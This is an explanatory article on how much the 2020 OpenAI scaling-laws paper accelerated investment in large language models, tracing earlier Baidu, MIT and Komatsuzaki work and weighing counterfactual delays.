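# How much did the 2020 neural scaling laws paper speed up investment in large AI models?

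## What the 2020 paper found and what counts as acceleration

Neural scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict how well an AI model will perform from its size, the amount of data it learns from, or the computing power used to train it. The best-known ones were published in January 2020, when Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the error of language models falls along smooth curves as each of these grows. That May, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor GPT-2, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Within a few years, several companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. People disagree about how much of that spending came sooner because of the scaling work, and whether somebody else would have found the same curves within months.

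Dario Amodei, who guided the 2020 project, had led safety research at OpenAI, and the authors thanked Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, both known for their work on risks from advanced AI, for discussions and feedback. Amodei and his co-authors Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown later helped found Anthropic, an AI company that presents safety as its purpose. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies, and that it mostly does not publish work on making models more capable.

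Critics think the 2020 work sped up AI development. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Ben Cottier's study for the think tank Rethink Priorities, quotes the researcher Toby Shevlane, who reported in 2020 that some risk-conscious AI researchers thought the GPT-3 paper more dangerous than the model. In the critics' view, that paper and OpenAI's others of that year showed onlookers what scale could achieve, and so left the world less time to prepare. Defenders usually reply that anyone with enough computers could have found the curves, and that a delay would have been short. Amodei has since come to want more time, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called for developers to slow the rate at which they make models more capable.

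### Loss, size, data and compute

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and the models in the 2020 paper used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. During training, a program feeds the model real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

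Researchers call the model's error its loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. They report the average loss over a large body of text held back from training, in units called nats. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, and one that gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3. A lower loss is better, but it can never reach zero because nobody can predict with certainty how a person will finish a sentence.

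N is the number of parameters, which measures a model's size. D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters, so C is roughly 6 × N × D. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, this gives about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10^23 that Cottier cites in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*.

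In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. If doubling a model's size lowers its loss by 5 percent at a million parameters, it also lowers it by 5 percent at a billion. A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, so a laboratory can fit the line to cheap models and extend it to estimate the loss an expensive model would reach before paying to train it.

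### The experiment and its three laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained many Transformers, a neural-network design that Google researchers had introduced in 2017. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, about the size of GPT-2. These counts exclude the embedding parameters, which translate tokens into numbers, because the trend is much cleaner without them. The training text was 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had upvoted. The team also trained on subsets as small as 22 million tokens to see the effect of a shortage of data.

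"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also found that a network's shape hardly mattered. With total size held fixed, the ratio of width to depth could change by a factor of 40 with only a slight change in loss, and a wide six-layer model came within 3 percent of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. LSTMs, an older kind of network, did as well as Transformers on the first tokens of a passage but worse on later ones. When the team tested the Transformers on books and Wikipedia, the loss was somewhat higher than on text like the training data, but it fell in parallel. These side results may have mattered as much as the curves to a laboratory considering a much larger model, because they suggested that it could enlarge the existing design without first inventing a new one.

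The main result is a set of three formulas. Each covers a situation in which one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful:

- L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, for a model of limited size trained on ample data until it stops improving.
- L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, for a large model with limited data, where training stops once the loss on held-back text no longer falls.
- L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, for limited compute spent in the most efficient way, with C in petaflop/s-days (one of these is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP).

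The large constants depend on how one splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning, so the exponents are the main finding. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, which would reduce a loss of 3 nats to about 2.7. The table shows the same calculations for all three exponents.

| Scarce resource | Exponent | Loss after doubling it | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
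|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 0.076 | × 0.95 | × 0.84 | about 9,000-fold |
| Tokens (D) | 0.095 | × 0.94 | × 0.80 | about 1,500-fold |
| Compute (C) | 0.050 | × 0.97 | × 0.89 | about a millionfold |

Some of these trends hold over more than six orders of magnitude, a range of a million to one, and the authors saw no sign of bending at the upper end. The data law covers a narrower range, a little over two orders of magnitude. Another formula combines model size and data, and it shows that the gains fade when one grows without the other. To avoid this, a model eight times larger needs about five times the data.

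### How to split a budget

A fixed amount of compute can train a small model for a long time or a large one briefly. The compute-optimal allocation is the split that gives the lowest loss, and Kaplan and colleagues found that it strongly favors larger models. In their fits, the best parameter count N grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the best amount of data D grows as C^0.27, so ten times the compute should go toward about 5 times the parameters and only about 2 times the data.

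Larger models learned more from each token, so they reached a given loss after seeing less text. The most efficient use of compute was therefore to train a large model and stop early, at a loss about 10 percent above where it would eventually settle. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" compared this with the usual practice of training almost to the end, which it defined as within 2 percent of that final loss. It estimated that stopping early reaches the same loss with 2.7 times the parameters, less than a seventh of the training steps and 65 percent less compute. Its practical advice was that "Big models may be more important than big data." DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper showed that this approach put too much of the compute into model size and too little into training data.

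The scaling analysis guided OpenAI's general approach to GPT-3 but did not determine the model's size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* says that, based on the analysis, OpenAI trained much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical. Yet for GPT-3's compute, the fitted formulas give an ideal size of roughly 500 billion parameters, nearly three times the 175 billion that OpenAI chose. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most about 20 percent more compute, and GPT-3 was well below that range.

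### What the authors left open

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" states that its power laws imply diminishing returns. Halving the loss takes a million times the compute, if the law holds that far (see the table's last column). A sceptic in 2020 could have read the same results as a reason not to spend money on larger models.

The trend also could not continue forever, and the paper estimates where it should fail. Under the efficient recipe, data grows slowly as compute (C) grows. The data law then allows the loss to fall only as about C^−0.03, while under the compute law it falls faster, as C^−0.05. Extended far enough, the compute law gives a lower loss than the data law allows, so at least one of the two must break down at or before the point where they cross. The paper puts that point at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, 10^12 parameters and 1.7 nats per token, but says these numbers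 could be off by a factor of ten either way. It describes the crossing as many orders of magnitude away. Four months later, GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, roughly a third of the central estimate.

An appendix to the paper lists some of its weaknesses. The authors had no solid theory of why the curves take the form they do, and they said that without one it is hard to tell when to trust the curves. Their fits were poor for the smallest datasets, and they had not studied techniques that help a model get more out of scarce data. They also said they might have failed to tune some setting that affects how models scale.

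For investment, though, the most important gap is between loss and usefulness, because customers pay for what a model can do, not for a lower loss. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether a falling loss improves performance on language tasks that people care about. They suspected that smooth curves might hide sudden changes in ability, just as the aggregate growth of an economy doesn't show the particular inventions behind it. Their experiments did not test this conjecture.

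OpenAI trained eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, partly to test whether the power law would continue and whether performance on tasks would follow it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that the loss stayed close to the predicted curve for another two orders of magnitude of compute, and that results improved with size on most tasks. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76 percent with no examples and 86 percent with a few, compared with the previous record of 68 percent. It still did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another. Earlier that year, another group had concluded from the small gain on LAMBADA between two successive record models that more hardware and data were not the way forward. So before the GPT-3 results came out in May 2020,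 a well-informed person could know about the curves and still doubt that a giant model was worth building.

### Three worlds to compare with

Counterfactual acceleration is how much earlier an event happened than it would have without a given cause. If rivals built their first model of GPT-3's kind in December and would otherwise have built it the following June, the acceleration is six months. If they would have built it in December anyway, the acceleration is zero. We can look up the actual date, but we have to estimate the date without the cause, and that estimate depends on exactly what we imagine removing.

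"The scaling laws paper" can loosely refer to three separate events. Anthropic says several of its future founders developed the scaling laws in 2019. OpenAI published them in January 2020. GPT-3 followed in May, and Anthropic describes that effort as "justified in part by these results". Estimating the speed-up means imagining a world without one of these events, and the comparison depends on which one is removed.

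In the no-measurement case, OpenAI never runs the scaling experiments, so there is no paper to publish, and GPT-3 may come later, or smaller, or not at all. The length of any delay depends on how much the experiments contributed to the decision to build GPT-3, which the words "in part" leave open. Developers were already enlarging their models without these formulas. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* lists models growing from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 11 billion in 2019 and 17 billion in early 2020. OpenAI might have built a model as large as GPT-3 because of that trend alone, or it might have built a much smaller one, since a tenfold jump beyond the largest existing model is easier to defend with a forecast.

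In the no-publication case, OpenAI still runs the experiments, keeps the results private and builds GPT-3 on schedule. Only outsiders lose information, and what they lose depends on whether the GPT-3 paper still appears, because that paper also plots loss against compute and shows the trend continuing.

In the case without GPT-3, other laboratories can still read in January 2020 that larger models will have lower loss, but nobody shows them in May what a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 can do. This case is relevant to the effect of the scaling work only to the extent that the scaling work caused GPT-3. A critic who blames the January paper for everything that followed GPT-3 also has to defend the claim that the paper led to GPT-3.

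### Four things one could date

The other event in the subtraction also needs a careful definition. The simplest choice is the date the regularity became known, but "known" can mean that somebody had published a power law, that somebody had published one for large Transformers together with a rule for allocating compute, or that the people who decide budgets believed it. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu published power laws for several kinds of neural network in 2017. Amodei wrote in 2026 that AI's scaling laws had over a decade of evidence behind them, which places the earliest evidence well before 2020. However, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the curves from the OpenAI paper to explain how language models scale.

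Another measure of acceleration is when a GPT-3-class model first existed outside OpenAI. Cottier defines this as a dense language model, one that uses the whole network for every token, trained with at least 10^23 FLOP and enough data to roughly fit the scaling laws. DeepMind had such a model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, according to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Meta published OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, after 23 months. Compute alone is a rough guide to which models qualify. Google's chatbot Meena, from January 2020, had used about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP according to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, yet Cottier does not count it as GPT-3-like. Google evidently had the computers for a training run of this size before GPT-3 appeared. Rethink Priorities concludes that Google and DeepMind were held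 back by a lack of insight into how useful such models are and how predictably they improve with scale. If that is right, the richest laboratories mainly lacked knowledge, and publishing it could matter a good deal.

Depending on the measure, investment accelerated in 2020 and 2021, when the first laboratories followed OpenAI, or in 2023 and after, when the industry committed most of the money and many other causes had come in. Microsoft's first billion-dollar investment in OpenAI came before the scaling paper, in July 2019. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern recalls that the GPT-3 paper met with little interest and much scoffing in May 2020, and that opinion changed over the next six months, after people had seen what the model could write. In later notes on the essay, Gwern credits the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 with panicking the largest companies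 into changing course.

The last kind of acceleration is reaching later AI milestones sooner, such as a model that can do a researcher's job. People worried about AI risk care most about these milestones, which are also the hardest to tie to a paper. If something else, such as the supply of chips, limits progress in the meantime, a head start on large models brings a later milestone forward by less than the head start itself. It could also bring the milestone forward by more, if early results attract money and talent that speed up later work.

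The answer depends heavily on the choice of case and outcome. Suppose OpenAI had kept the scaling results private but had still released the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. Outsiders would then have seen the scaling curve about four months later than they did, or less if another group had published before May. The delay to a rival GPT-3-class model might have been close to zero. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the biggest accelerating factor for the models that followed, and that publicity would have been unchanged.

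Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had withheld both the January scaling laws paper and the GPT-3 paper, six months would have passed, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months, before another developer discovered either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it. This estimate covers two papers and two possible discoveries, so it does not isolate the effect of the January paper. If OpenAI had never measured the scaling curves, and had delayed GPT-3 because it lacked a forecast, a rival's model might have taken even longer to appear. But the chips that trained the models of 2023 might still have reached the market at about the same time.

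## Scaling measurements published before 2020

Outsiders would still have had earlier scaling measurements to use if OpenAI had kept its own private in January 2020. Researchers had been plotting error against training data for decades, and in December 2017 a team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published power laws for four kinds of deep learning task. These earlier publications limit how much difference the 2020 paper can have made, to the extent that they already contained its results.

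### Learning curves up to 2017

A learning curve plots a model's error on new examples against the number of examples it learned from. By the early 1990s theorists expected this curve to follow a power law, ε(m) = α × m^β, where ε is the error, m is the number of training examples, α is a constant that depends on the problem, and β is a negative exponent that sets how steeply the error falls. In 1992 Shun-ichi Amari and colleagues derived exponents of −0.5, −1 and −2, depending on what they assumed about the problem. The simplest example of a power law is the error in estimating a coin's bias by counting heads. The exponent is −0.5, so four times as many flips halve the error.

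Few people had checked this on real tasks. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues reviewed the earlier measurements before adding Baidu's own. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill had trained programs to choose between easily confused words, using increasing amounts of text from a billion-word collection. Hestness and colleagues saw a power law in those results, and estimated that the model size needed to fit the data had grown as m^0.72, where m is the amount of data. A team including Amodei described Baidu's speech recognizer Deep Speech 2 in 2016. With the model fixed at 68 million parameters, its word errors fell as a power law as the team added recordings. Chen Sun and colleagues, who studied image classifiers in 2017, concluded instead that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, though the two curves look much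 alike over a limited range.

A specialist in 2017 could have known of power laws in a few separate tasks. Nobody had yet shown that these laws hold across deep learning, or explained why the exponents on real tasks were so much smaller than theory predicted.

### What Baidu measured

Hestness and colleagues tested six neural networks on translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they took a leading model design, shuffled the training data and divided it into portions, each about twice the size of the one before. The largest portion was between 100 and 1,000 times the size of the smallest. They scored every model for a task on the same held-out data.

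The team spent most of its effort choosing the size of the model. A model that is too small stops improving as data is added. A speech recognizer with 1.7 million parameters leveled off at about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. The team therefore searched for the best model for each amount of data. They removed regularization, which is meant to keep a network from memorizing its training data, and tried many small networks on the smallest portion of the data. They used the size of the best one to decide roughly where to search on the next portion. Each point on the final curve is the lowest error they could find for that much data. The experiments would have taken about 50 years on a single GPU.

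The results differed widely between tasks. The last column of the table follows from the exponents, on the assumption that each power law continues.

| Task | Exponent for data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Language models that predict words | −0.066 | about 36,000-fold |
| Language models that predict characters | −0.094 | about 1,600-fold |
| Translation | −0.128 | about 225-fold |
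| Speech recognition | −0.30 | about 10-fold |
| Image classification (errors on the first guess) | −0.31 | about 9-fold |

Language models followed the cleanest curves but improved the least with more data. A company that read these results in 2018 and had money to spend on data had a better case for spending it on speech or images, where ten times as much data would halve the error. Hestness and colleagues observed that language models would need far more data to improve significantly.

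Hestness and colleagues also found that a network's design changed the height of its curve but hardly affected the slope. For word models, they compared LSTMs of two and four layers with recurrent highway networks, which have a quite different internal structure. All had nearly the same exponent, although the four-layer LSTMs did about 1.5 percent worse than the two-layer ones. Swapping the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, lowered the error of the character models by about 5 percent and again hardly affected the slope. They wrote that advances in architecture often depend on "unreliable epiphany", and presented larger datasets and more computation as the lower-risk way to improve.

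The best model size was also predictable. For the two-layer LSTMs, it grew as the amount of data raised to the power 0.69, close to the exponent of 0.72 for Banko and Brill's much older programs.

The curves are less reliable at the largest dataset sizes than the clean exponents suggest. As the data grew, the larger models became hard to train and drifted above the trend. For word models, this began at about 10 percent of the dataset. The team attributed the drift to poor settings and searched for better ones, which brought most of the models back to the line or just above it. That diagnosis may well have been right, but tuning models until they fit an expected line makes the results a weaker test of that line. The team also repeatedly ran out of GPU memory on the largest datasets, and its longest training runs took six weeks.

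Hestness and colleagues wrote that because the curves are predictable, a laboratory can work out how much computation a given accuracy will require and plan its capacity, and chip designers can estimate how much a faster chip will improve accuracy. Baidu Research's own summary of the paper also stressed "the importance of continued computational scaling". However, the paper did not give a formula for error as a function of compute.

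### The 2019 projection

In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, who had all worked on the 2017 paper, used its formulas to estimate the data and model size needed to reach target accuracies. They took the targets from experts and from earlier estimates of the lowest possible error. The best word models of the time had a loss of 3.37 nats per word, and the target was 2.48, close to an estimated lower bound for English text. Reaching it would take 100 times the data and a model 23 times larger, or about 77 billion words and 23.8 billion parameters. The target for character models would take 146 billion parameters. The three researchers expected models to "easily reach into the 100s of billions of parameters", and GPT-3 reached 175 billion in 2020.

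Their formulas for large word models also give about six operations per parameter per word, the same rule of thumb that Kaplan and colleagues used for Transformers. At that rate, one pass through the 77 billion words would take on the order of 10^22 FLOP, about a tenth or less of the compute used to train GPT-3.

The projected word model needed a feasible amount of compute, but the researchers thought it would be very hard to train in a reasonable time. On a single chip of the period, one pass through the data would take about 84 years, or 9,600 years for the character model. To shorten the word model's run, they first considered a more efficient version of the LSTM that needed less arithmetic. They then considered running 512 copies of the model at once on different parts of the data, with each copy split across four chips because it would not fit in the memory of one. With these changes,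 a pass would take 7.2 days on 2,048 chips, but only 14.5 percent of the chips' capacity would go to useful arithmetic.

In their 2019 paper, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos advised hardware makers to build chips with much more memory, suited to recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which process text one step at a time. OpenAI was already building its language models with transformers, which process all the tokens of a training passage together. A laboratory director who read the paper would have learned that very large language models were a reasonable goal but would run badly on the chips then on sale.

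### What the 2020 paper added

Set side by side, the two groups' results overlap most on data and least on compute.

| Question | Baidu, 2017 and 2019 | OpenAI, January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| How does error fall with data? | Power laws for text, translation, images and speech | Power law for text |
| How does error fall with model size? | No separate law, only the best size for each amount of data | Power law over six orders of magnitude |
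| How does error fall with compute? | No law; compute worked out afterwards for chosen targets | Power law over eight orders of magnitude |
| How much text did the models learn from? | Under 1 million to about 300 million words | 22 million to 23 billion tokens |
| Which networks modeled text? | LSTMs and recurrent highway networks | Transformers, with LSTMs for comparison |
| Does design matter? | It shifts the curve but not the slope | Shape hardly matters, but LSTMs fall behind on later tokens |
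| How should one split a compute budget? | No rule | Mostly on a larger model |

Readers of the Baidu papers already knew that error falls as a power law of dataset size, that the right model size is predictable, and that scaling up dependably improves results. The OpenAI experiment did not cover a much wider range of dataset sizes, although its largest dataset had about 50 times as many words as Baidu's.

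The law for compute was the largest addition, because compute is what a laboratory buys with its budget. With Baidu's formulas, a manager had to pick a target, find the data and model size it required, and then estimate the cost. Kaplan and colleagues gave a curve that relates compute directly to loss. They also showed that the early part of a training run roughly predicts the loss the model would reach with much longer training, so a laboratory could check its forecast before spending the whole budget.

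Another result from Kaplan and colleagues bears on the obstacle that had troubled the Baidu researchers in 2019. Many chips can work on a training run at once only if each step processes a large batch of text. The useful batch size turned out to grow as the loss falls, so in their fits the number of steps rises with compute only as C^0.03. A run with a billion times the compute would need fewer than twice as many steps. Anyone who believed this and could buy and connect enough chips had much less reason to fear that training would take decades.

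### Two rules for data

The papers appear to contradict each other about how much data a larger model needs. In the Baidu experiments, the best model size N grew roughly as D^0.7, where D is the amount of data, so data must grow as about N^1.4. Kaplan and colleagues let data grow as N^0.74. A model eight times larger needs nearly 20 times the data under the Baidu rule and about 5 times under the OpenAI rule.

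Much of the gap comes from what each team held fixed. Hestness and colleagues fixed the amount of data and searched for the model size with the lowest error. They had removed regularization, so a network that was too large could memorize its data and do worse on new text, which lowered the best size. Kaplan and colleagues asked how much data a model of a given size needs to avoid a noticeable rise in loss, and they stopped training when the loss on held-out text no longer fell. The teams also used different networks and counted parameters differently. Baidu's totals include the embedding parameters that OpenAI left out.

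Neither of these rules holds compute fixed. OpenAI's compute-optimal allocation does, and it adds even less data as models grow. D grows only as N^0.37, so a model eight times larger gets about twice the text. Nobody could have derived this allocation from the Baidu curves, because Hestness and colleagues compared models by the error they reached, regardless of the compute used.

The difference would have mattered to a laboratory planning a model of GPT-3's size. Extending the 2019 word-model formula to 175 billion parameters gives a requirement of about 1.5 trillion words, at least five times the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used, and so at least five times the compute. This is a large extrapolation from a rule for LSTMs. Still, a team that trusted it would probably have planned a smaller model or a much more expensive one. OpenAI's allocation, which the Chinchilla paper later corrected,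 made a very large model look cheap to train.

### Was Baidu first?

The question of who discovered scaling laws first came up again in late 2024, after Amodei recalled on a podcast that he had noticed similar effects at Baidu ten years before. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China’s Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* described the renewed debate. That December, Andrew Ng, Baidu's former chief scientist, modestly called his team's result "a precursor to OpenAI's scaling laws" in *Phi-4 Breaks Size Barrier, HunyuanVideo Narrows Open Source Gap*, an issue of his newsletter, The Batch.

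In Nutanix's podcast episode *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024), Greg Diamos, a co-author of both Baidu papers, says that the work gave his group "a repeatable recipe for intelligence". By his account, it began when Jesse Engel, a materials scientist in the laboratory, was varying all the settings of a speech recognizer and noticed how regularly it improved with more data and more parameters. Diamos later took over a group of about 40 researchers and had them spend a year trying to reproduce the pattern or break it, but they could not break it.

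Baidu clearly has priority over OpenAI on scaling with data, and Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, says the modern study of scaling laws "arguably started" with Baidu's 2017 paper. OpenAI has the better claim on scaling with compute and how to divide that compute. The dispute has lasted partly because people use "scaling laws" for both.

### Why so little followed

If Baidu's researchers had the essential result in 2017, it is odd that it had so little visible effect. They tried to publicize it, and in September 2018 Hestness (2018) presented the argument at an industry conference in San Francisco, in *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*. But Villalobos wrote in 2023 that research of this kind had only recently become widely known and been put into practice.

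If informed people already knew the 2020 paper's result, it can hardly have sped up their spending. KDnuggets' *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018) remarks that people had known about the advantage of more data for some time, at least since a 2009 Google paper, and credits Baidu with helping to quantify it. But few people seem to have held the much stronger belief that they could predict the loss a given budget would achieve. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers before the 2020s were looking to changes in architecture for progress.

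It seems more likely that the finding went unused because few readers took it as advice about spending. In *New Evidence Points to a Potentially Superior Deep Learning Project Management Strategy*, for instance, the medical-imaging company Aidoc took it as advice on running projects. Ng recounts an earlier case with a different outcome in the same issue of The Batch. Around 2010, his Stanford group had a chart showing that a range of models did better the larger they were. He names it as the main reason he pushed to start Google Brain, Google's deep-learning team, with scaling as its top goal. The chart was far cruder than Baidu's power laws, but Ng believed it and was in a position to get the computers.

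Diamos thinks something similar happened with his own group's work. He says that Amodei, who had worked in the same laboratory, "really got it" and carried the idea into GPT-2. Diamos is recalling another person's reasoning years later, has a stake in the credit, and misdates the 2017 paper by a year. But if he is roughly right, OpenAI already had some of the reasons to build a very large model before it ran the 2020 experiments, and canceling them might have delayed GPT-3 less than one would otherwise think.

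Baidu's public result about scaling went largely unused by outsiders for the 25 months between its paper and OpenAI's. Without OpenAI's publication, the further delay would probably have been shorter than this history suggests. In 2017 the curves for language came from LSTMs, whose returns looked poor and which were hard to train across many chips. By the end of 2019 laboratories had Transformers with billions of parameters and knew how to train them. Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues were also closing the gap in the theory, having just published a formula that combined model size and data, as Villalobos notes.

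## Near-simultaneous findings and the theory of multiple discovery

In September 2019, four months before OpenAI published its scaling laws, a group led from MIT posted a formula that predicts a neural network's error from both its size and the amount of its training data. Smaller findings had come out earlier that year. Other researchers were close to parts of the OpenAI result, but nobody had published all of it, and the missing parts were mostly those a laboratory would use to plan a budget.

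### A joint formula for size and data

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, wanted to know how much data and how large a model were needed to reach a given level of performance. They trained networks on six labeled image datasets and three text datasets, using dozens of combinations of model size and amount of data. Their largest language model, a Transformer variant, had 41 million parameters and was trained on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. They also trained versions with as little as 1/4,096 of the parameters and 1/32 of the text.

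Baidu's team had searched for the best model at each amount of data. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead chose a rule in advance for enlarging the network, mostly by making it wider, and left every other setting alone. With this rule, anyone making a forecast for a large model also knew exactly which model to build. But settings that suit a small network may not suit a large one, a problem the researchers left for later work.

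When the amount of data stayed the same, the error fell roughly as a power law as the model grew, then leveled off at a height that depended on the data. The same thing happened when the data grew and the model did not. A simple formula with both properties is a sum:

ε(m, n) = a × n^−α + b × m^−β + c

Here n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters, and c is the error that would remain if both were unlimited. The first term is large when data is scarce, and the second is large when the model is too small. A further adjustment covers networks that do no better than guessing.

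In the most demanding test, the team fitted the formula only to models with at most a 16th of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the data, then predicted the error of larger combinations. On ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labeled photographs, the predictions differed from the measured error by 4.5 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percent. On the Wikipedia text, the average difference was 0.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percent. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel in these averages, so the standard deviations better indicate how far off a single forecast might be.

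The MIT study's forecasts are good over a small increase in scale. GPT-3 had over 4,000 times as many parameters as the largest language model in that study, but only about 120 times as many as the largest that OpenAI trained for its scaling paper. An investor would have needed much more faith to fund a model of that size on the MIT formula alone than on OpenAI's paper.

Kaplan and colleagues wrote in a footnote that the MIT-led paper appeared after they had completed their own work, and that it makes similar predictions about size and data. Rosenfeld (2021) describes OpenAI's results in his doctoral thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, as "following our work" and confirming it at a much larger scale. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI could have finished its work before the MIT-led paper appeared and still published later. Kaplan and colleagues had an interest in claiming independence,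 but Anthropic also dates the discovery to 2019. If the footnote is right, two groups found the joint law separately within months of each other. In that case, OpenAI's publication did not make the law public any sooner, because the MIT-led group had already published it.

By December 2019 the MIT paper also explained how to reach a given error with the least compute. If every training run makes the same number of passes over its data, compute is proportional to model size times dataset size, m × n. Compute is lowest when (bβ/α) × n^α / m^β = 1, so data should grow as m^(β/α). Rosenfeld and colleagues presented this as one example of how their formula could be used, and did not say how large a language model should be.

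A reader could have worked that out with better measurements. With the exponents OpenAI later published for size and data, the rule implies that the best model size grows as about C^0.56. This is well below the C^0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues recommended and closer to the finding in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper. The calculation is rough because OpenAI's formulas lack the constant c. Still, a second discoverer might well have given laboratories different advice about how to spend their money.

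### Partial finds in 2019

*One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) came closest to addressing the question of budgets. Komatsuzaki, who worked alone with one GPU, posted it from Georgia Tech that June. He objected to the habit of training a language model on the same text dozens of times. Each pass through the data is called an epoch, and by his count Google's language model BERT had trained for 40. A model given only fresh text reached the same loss in a third to a half of the steps needed by a model trained for ten epochs on a smaller dataset. The loss also fell as a power law of the number of steps, with an exponent of −0.067, almost the same as the exponent Baidu had found for the amount of data.

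Komatsuzaki then asked how large the model should be. He trained models of 18, 45 and 128 million parameters, shifted their learning curves to account for the different amounts of compute each step used, and found where the curves crossed. The smallest model was the most efficient for short runs and the largest for long ones. From the crossings he calculated that training was most efficient somewhere between 1.8 and 11.5 tokens per parameter, and he suggested aiming for about 5.

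If the ratio of data to model size is fixed, both grow as C^0.5, where C is compute. At GPT-3's compute, that gives about 100 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. These figures deserve little weight, because they extrapolate by a factor of 800 from a rule based on three small models, and the tokens in his experiments were whole words. But a laboratory that believed the rule and had OpenAI's budget would have built a model of roughly GPT-3's size. Kaplan and colleagues cited the paper and noted parallels with their own findings on allocating compute.

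EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers that Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le of Google described in 2019, is a less closely related case. Tan and Le found that enlarging a network's depth, its width and the resolution of its images together works better than enlarging any one of them. They were not looking for a scaling law and gave no formula for how much the error would fall, but the regularity was present in their well-known results. Rosenfeld and colleagues later found that their own formula fitted the published EfficientNet results, and Kaplan and colleagues saw an approximate power law between accuracy and model size in the same family.

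The two papers closest to OpenAI's were mainly about saving computation. Komatsuzaki thought his methods might cut the cost of training models like BERT and GPT-2 by a factor of ten. He wrote that continued scaling might close the gap between language models and people, but he considered scaling alone too expensive to be practical. Rosenfeld and colleagues mentioned the environmental case for efficient computing. A manager who read both papers could have concluded that the next model should be cheaper.

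### How long each part took to reappear

The table lists the first publication of each regularity and the next one from another group. The time between them is useful evidence only if the later group worked independently, because otherwise it does not show how soon that group would have found the result on its own.

| Regularity | First publication | Next publication | Gap | Was the later group independent? |
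|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss against data, across several kinds of task | Baidu, December 2017 | Rosenfeld and colleagues, September 2019 | 21 months | No, they built on Baidu's paper |
| Loss against size and data jointly | Rosenfeld and colleagues, September 2019 | Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020 | 4 months | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
| Compute-optimal allocation for language models, from three small models | Komatsuzaki, June 2019 | Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020 | 7 months | Unclear, since OpenAI cited the earlier paper |
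| Loss against compute for language models | Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020 | No clearly independent one | Unknown | Later groups, including DeepMind's Chinchilla team, knew of the 2020 paper |
| Compute-optimal allocation for language models, fitted over a wide range | Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020 | No clearly independent one | Unknown | As above |

The first row understates how often people found the power law for data. Rosenfeld and colleagues list three groups besides Baidu that reported one between 2015 and 2018. By 2020, this part of the result would have become known even without the scaling laws paper.

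The rows without an independent second publication matter most for investment, but outsiders may have been closer to a compute law than those rows suggest, because one follows from the joint formula. If a laboratory always picks the combination of model size and data that needs the least compute, the part of the error above the floor falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where C is compute. OpenAI's exponents for size and data then give about C^−0.042, not far from the C^−0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted. Anyone with the December version of the MIT paper could have done this algebra in an afternoon. Showing that the law held for real Transformers over eight orders of magnitude of compute took far more work, and fewer groups could afford it.

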